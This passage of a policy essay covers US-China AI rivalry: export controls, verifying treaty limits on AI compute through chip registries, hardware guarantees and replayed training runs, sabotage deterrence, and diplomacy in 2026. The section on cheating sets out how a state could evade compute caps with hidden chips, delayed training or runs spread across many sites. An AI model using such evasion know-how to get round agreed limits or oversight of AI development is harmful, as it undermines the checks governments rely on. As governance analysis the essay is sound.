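A threefold annual fall is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The rate may well be higher now that AI does part of the research.

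The formula assumes that the rival's compute stays the same. If it also grows, the rival catches up sooner. The last column assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, roughly as fast as leading developers' training runs had been growing.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay if the rival's compute stays the same | Delay if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 14 months |
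| 3 times | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 7 months |

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged behind the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The average is far less than two years but not far below the eleven months in the last column. With a threefold fall and fourfold growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold disadvantage.

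Several things could explain why the lag is not longer. Chinese developers may have had more compute for their biggest training runs than a tenfold disadvantage implies, partly by smuggling and renting chips, and distillation lets them skip some work. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model trained specifically to do well on those tests. Comparisons of released models leave out the stronger ones that companies keep for themselves.

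If the November rule ended the growth in Chinese companies' compute while American compute kept quadrupling, the lag would widen by nearly seven months every year. The rule will probably not work that well, because Chinese factories also produce chips, but it could still matter a great deal. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

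The lag between two countries' best models also understates the disadvantage of the country with fewer chips. A country that has matched its rival's model but has a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies. If AI systems do much of the research on sensors or weapons, that country will have a tenth as many artificial researchers.

### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official estimated in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. If the middle estimate of smuggling is right, smugglers may have supplied almost as much computing power as Huawei. AsiaOne concludes that the controls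 have so far helped to keep American companies ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding ways round them.

Opponents of a ban argue that it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and teaches Beijing never to depend on America again. In his Senate statement, Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it has some merit. The United States would lose the option of cutting off customers in a crisis if they had already switched from Nvidia's chips and software to Huawei's.

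China has responded by trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype with some help from former ASML staff. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that, which would mean the strongest chokepoint lasts only a few more years.

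It is less clear that the American controls caused this. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rules on AI chips. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Beijing is therefore pursuing independence for its own reasons, and selling it more chips would probably not have changed its mind. The controls may still have added urgency and persuaded private Chinese companies, which preferred Nvidia's chips, to help.

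Controls on chipmaking equipment look more valuable than controls on chips alone, because withholding chips creates demand for Chinese replacements and a shortage of machines limits how many China can make. Selling China powerful chips such as the H200 while withholding the machines gives it computing power now in order to keep it dependent on American chips, a dependence that Beijing is trying to end anyway.

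The length of the delay matters more for military balances than who wins this argument. A lag of one or two years is long enough to repair software, change codes or build some decoys, but much too short to replace a class of submarines. Chip controls can therefore give a country time to prepare for AI-assisted hacking, but they cannot by themselves protect a submarine fleet from better detection methods.

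## Agreeing limits on AI and checking them

Unlike export controls, an agreed limit on AI would bind both sides, so each would need a way to check whether the other was complying.

### What states could limit

States could limit the total compute each side owns, the size of a single training run, particular military uses of AI, or deployment (putting a finished model into use). The judgements in the table are rough.

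| Limit | Example | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Neither side may own more than a set number of advanced chips | Largely, because few factories make them, though chips already sold are harder to trace |
| Size of a training run | No run above 10²⁷ operations | Probably, in data centres that inspectors know about |
| Hunting missile submarines | No AI in systems that search for them | Hardly at all, because the same software finds attack submarines |
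| Authorising a nuclear launch | A human must make the decision | No, because no state would open its command systems to inspectors |
| Deployment | No release before agreed safety tests | Yes for public models, no for those a military keeps to itself |

The limits that are easiest to check are also the least precise. A cap on the size of training runs would hold back medical research along with weapons research, but it would still allow a small neural network for hunting submarines, which would fall far below the cap. A ban on using AI to hunt missile submarines would address the danger directly, but neither side could tell whether the other was obeying it.

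*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of compute in a training run as an imprecise stand-in for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a dangerous model directly. It sets inspectors the goals of finding the compute, confirming that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of tests on models are genuine.

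### Counting the chips

The first step is to find out who has the chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body register chip factories, some of their equipment, the chips themselves and the data centres that use them. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that factories were not making unregistered chips and that owners still had the chips they had bought.

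The body would take a census of chips already sold, based on the makers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage, because a fairly small number of companies own most of these chips. But they accept that nobody could prove a government had no secret data centre, since the government might make companies falsify their records. Intelligence agencies would have to look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, or for AI researchers who suddenly changed their behaviour.

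Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. An inspector's server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be less than 300 km from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

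Inspecting a data centre should reveal less than inspecting a navy's seabed microphones. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved or opened the chips, but not what the chips are calculating. The locations of large data centres are also hardly secret, because satellites can see the buildings and their power supplies.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

The next step is to determine whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. An inspector could often tell by measuring only the traffic between groups of chips, because training needs constant exchanges among thousands of chips and running a model does not. This is becoming harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and learn from its successes, and these attempts look much like ordinary use.

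Inspectors can check more thoroughly by repeating part of the training. The developer records the state of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors choose some intervals at random and run them again. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified the records for a tenth of them, repeating 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record and uses 3% as much compute as the original run. However, the inspectors need access to the model and its training data, so the developer has to trust them or the sealed computer they use.

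Cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid that problem by confirming a calculation without revealing its contents. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that proving a calculation would take 500,000 times as much compute as the calculation itself. At that rate, proving a millionth of a training run would take half as much compute as the whole run.

The same paper proposes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If the six were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of catching a large violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would catch it.

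### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose building the checks into the hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors what the AI chip does. A secure enclosure protects the device and disables it if someone tries to tamper with it.

Such a device could simply provide proof. It might sign a statement that a training run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations, without revealing the model or the data. The owner could refuse to supply the statement, so this works only if other states would punish a refusal. The device could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden calculations, which would work even if smugglers had taken the chip abroad. Or it could stop working unless an outside authority regularly renewed its licence. (Few governments would want to give a rival that much power over their computers.)

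Aarne and Petrie also suggest using these guarantees to support strategic stability, by reassuring states about the balance of power and their own sovereignty. A government with proof that a rival's AI work would not undermine its nuclear deterrent would have less reason to sabotage that work or put its missiles on higher alert.

It is hard to see how a chip could provide such proof for submarine detection. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a calculation is not malicious in itself, since the same search for software flaws can help an attacker or a defender. Similarly, a program that picks out the sound of a submarine could protect a harbour or help to disarm an enemy. It could also run on ordinary chips that lack the device. It would be more realistic to guarantee a cap on the compute used by large research projects that might improve many sensors at once. The cap could slow a sudden advance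 across the field, but it would not rule out any particular detector.

Several engineering problems remain unsolved.

- The enclosure would not be perfectly tamper-proof, at least at first, against a state that could work on it undisturbed. Engineers can prove some properties of software mathematically, but physical defences are much harder to verify.
- A state might suspect a rival of hiding a weakness in the design, as some people suspected the NSA of doing with its elliptic-curve seeds.
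- Military systems are especially difficult. Nobody has shown how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip in a drone when war breaks out, or how to check the chip without revealing secrets about the drone.
- Millions of existing chips lack the device. Owners might return some to have it fitted, and inspectors would have to keep track of the rest.

Rival blocs that distrust each other could design the device together from scratch, or each could supply its own monitoring processor, with the device locking if the two outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, which would be bearable. But both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

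Inspectors would also closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. If only a single device were compromised, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against secret training, which takes thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, which may take only a single chip.

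### How many chips a cheat would need

Suppose that states agree to ban training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more. To complete such a run in 90 days, a developer would need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 320,000 chips. A government that hid 1% of that number, or 3,200 chips, would need about 25 years to complete the run on them. Inspectors could therefore overlook thousands of chips and still catch a violation.

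Losing track of 1% of chips is more worrying when it is 1% of a whole country's supply. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, the missing 50,000 could complete the run in 19 months. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 could complete it in seven months if one owner had them all.

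Training a model of a given ability also takes less compute over time. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁷ operations today, assuming that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year.

| Hidden chips | If training starts now | If it starts in two years | If it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 (1% of those needed) | 25 years | 2.7 years | 11 months |
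| 16,000 (5%) | 4.9 years | 7 months | 2 months |
| 32,000 (10%) | 2.5 years | 3 months | 1 month |

A cheat with 3,200 chips would do best to wait three years and then train for 11 months, and so have the model in about four years instead of 25. The parties could cut the limit to a third of its level each year to keep up, but after three years they would be policing runs that need only 12,000 chips for 90 days, and far more organisations can afford 12,000 chips than 320,000.

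A cheat could also divide the run among 20 sites with 16,000 chips each, which would be harder to spot than a single large data centre. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model. If the model had a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one exchange over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds. That would be impractical after every ten-second training step, but newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would add only about 3% to the training time.

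Aarne and Petrie think limits on compute could survive these changes. They doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on thousands of home computers, and they expect that chips with the device could detect and block training spread over many sites. They note that better methods also help the developers with the most chips. The best-equipped states would stay ahead and could use their stronger AI to develop countermeasures before others caught up.

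The last argument is convincing for dangers that states can counter quickly, such as attacks on software. It is weaker for a new way of finding submarines, because fleets take a long time to replace. Negotiators would also have to set the limit partly by guesswork. Pruet and colleagues note that AI companies have yet to answer how much compute the most important abilities need.

### Deterrence by sabotage

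*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies more on threats than on treaties. If a state seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and covertly interfering with training, then move to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The three writers call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that the threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and that it should deter any state from trying to dominate.

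The strategy combines this threat with non-proliferation, meant mainly to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make developers build safeguards into their models. The great powers would keep their own AI, much as the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. States would also compete, for example by making more AI chips at home.

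One objection is that a rival may not know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous advance in AI might come from a better method that requires no new construction. If a government monitors ten large foreign projects and has a 5% chance each year of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it has a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake that year. Supporters reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states could agree to inspections to prevent mistakes. But a state that relies on spies will get warning only until its rival improves security.

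Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that stops a run may set them back only a few hours' work plus the time needed for repairs. If each attack caused a three-month delay, the saboteur would have to succeed four times a year to stop progress. Supporters can answer that a state might not invest hundreds of billions of dollars in a project its rivals could keep interrupting. But Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and a state that believed its survival was at stake would probably persist with AI too.

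The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a state to attack first, on uncertain evidence, while its rival is still developing the technology. It is closer to Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor than to the Cold War standoff. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that a bombing would kill few people. These measures would help, but a nuclear-armed state might still retaliate for the loss of its most valuable industry.

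The threat of sabotage could also undermine verification, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, and to resist inspections, as Iran has done since the strikes of 2025. The strategy would be a dangerous substitute for an agreement and is most useful as a reason to negotiate one, since a state that could prove its projects were harmless would be less likely to be attacked.

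### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss military AI, but they have not agreed to limit chips, training runs or models. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further at a summit in Washington, agreeing to hold regular talks on AI and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking a rival's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. However, it was unclear which incidents the two countries would report, according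 to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement that still called it AI.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods could help later inspectors because the two sides would at least agree on what a test result meant. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

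After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean very little, since an officer who has to approve 1,000 targets in a day has 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours.

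The promise, like the Seabed Treaty, was probably easy to make because it matched what both governments already wanted. Few leaders would willingly let a machine start a war. The promise may still be useful if it discourages commanders from automating decisions under pressure, though a rival could not tell whether they had done so.

The United States and China have kept harder questions out of their talks on an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Disputes over those controls remained after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaving these questions out made it easier to agree on the alert channel, but it also means neither side has yet offered a major concession. Trump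 and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Talks among larger groups of countries have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on possible rules by 2028 for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference did not decide whether any rules would be binding.

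ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, any one of which can block a decision. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28%. Supporters of binding rules could write a treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the countries that make the most advanced autonomous weapons.

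### What to offer the states left behind

Other states have little reason to accept a limit that preserves the leaders' advantage unless they get something in return, as non-nuclear states did under the NPT. Aarne and Petrie mention a comparable arrangement for AI, in which members follow common safety rules and restrict what they supply to outsiders. The leaders could offer other states benefits for joining.

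| Offer | Attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use of strong models over the internet | Cheap and quick to provide | The supplier can cut it off |
| Chips with hardware guarantees | The state can run models on its own territory | It may fear a hidden way to disable them |
| A share of a common pool of compute | Helps states that cannot afford a data centre | Someone has to pay for it and divide it up |
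| Early help with repairing software | Protects against AI-assisted hacking | Reveals flaws before everyone has repaired them |
| Limits on hunting missile submarines | Reassures a nuclear-armed state about its deterrent | Very difficult to check |

Sharing compute need not create many new rivals. If the United States put 1% of its five million AI chips into a common pool, it could give 100 countries 500 chips each. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the pool would cost about $900 million a year. A country would need about 160 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations on its 500 chips. But it could use them to run a powerful model whose weights were openly available or stolen, so sharing chips would spread the use of AI more than the ability to develop it.

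The reliability of an offer of AI access matters as much as its generosity. Suppose a state expects a net gain worth 1 from building its own advanced AI. Access to foreign models worth 1.5 would be better if it were certain to last. But if the state thinks there is an even chance that the supplier will cut it off and leave it with nothing, the offer is worth only 0.75, so the state will build its own. The American order that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 will have made promises of lasting access harder to believe. A group of suppliers could make them more credible by agreeing that no member could end access alone.

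Commercial benefits would matter much less to a nuclear-armed state that fears for its deterrent. If Russia expects American AI to help locate its mobile missiles, it is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI in return for cheap access to American models. It would want limits on the systems that threaten those missiles, or time to protect the missiles.

China has less need of American technology. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own. Offering more chips would therefore do little to persuade China to accept a limit. China would value a binding cap on American training runs more, but Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
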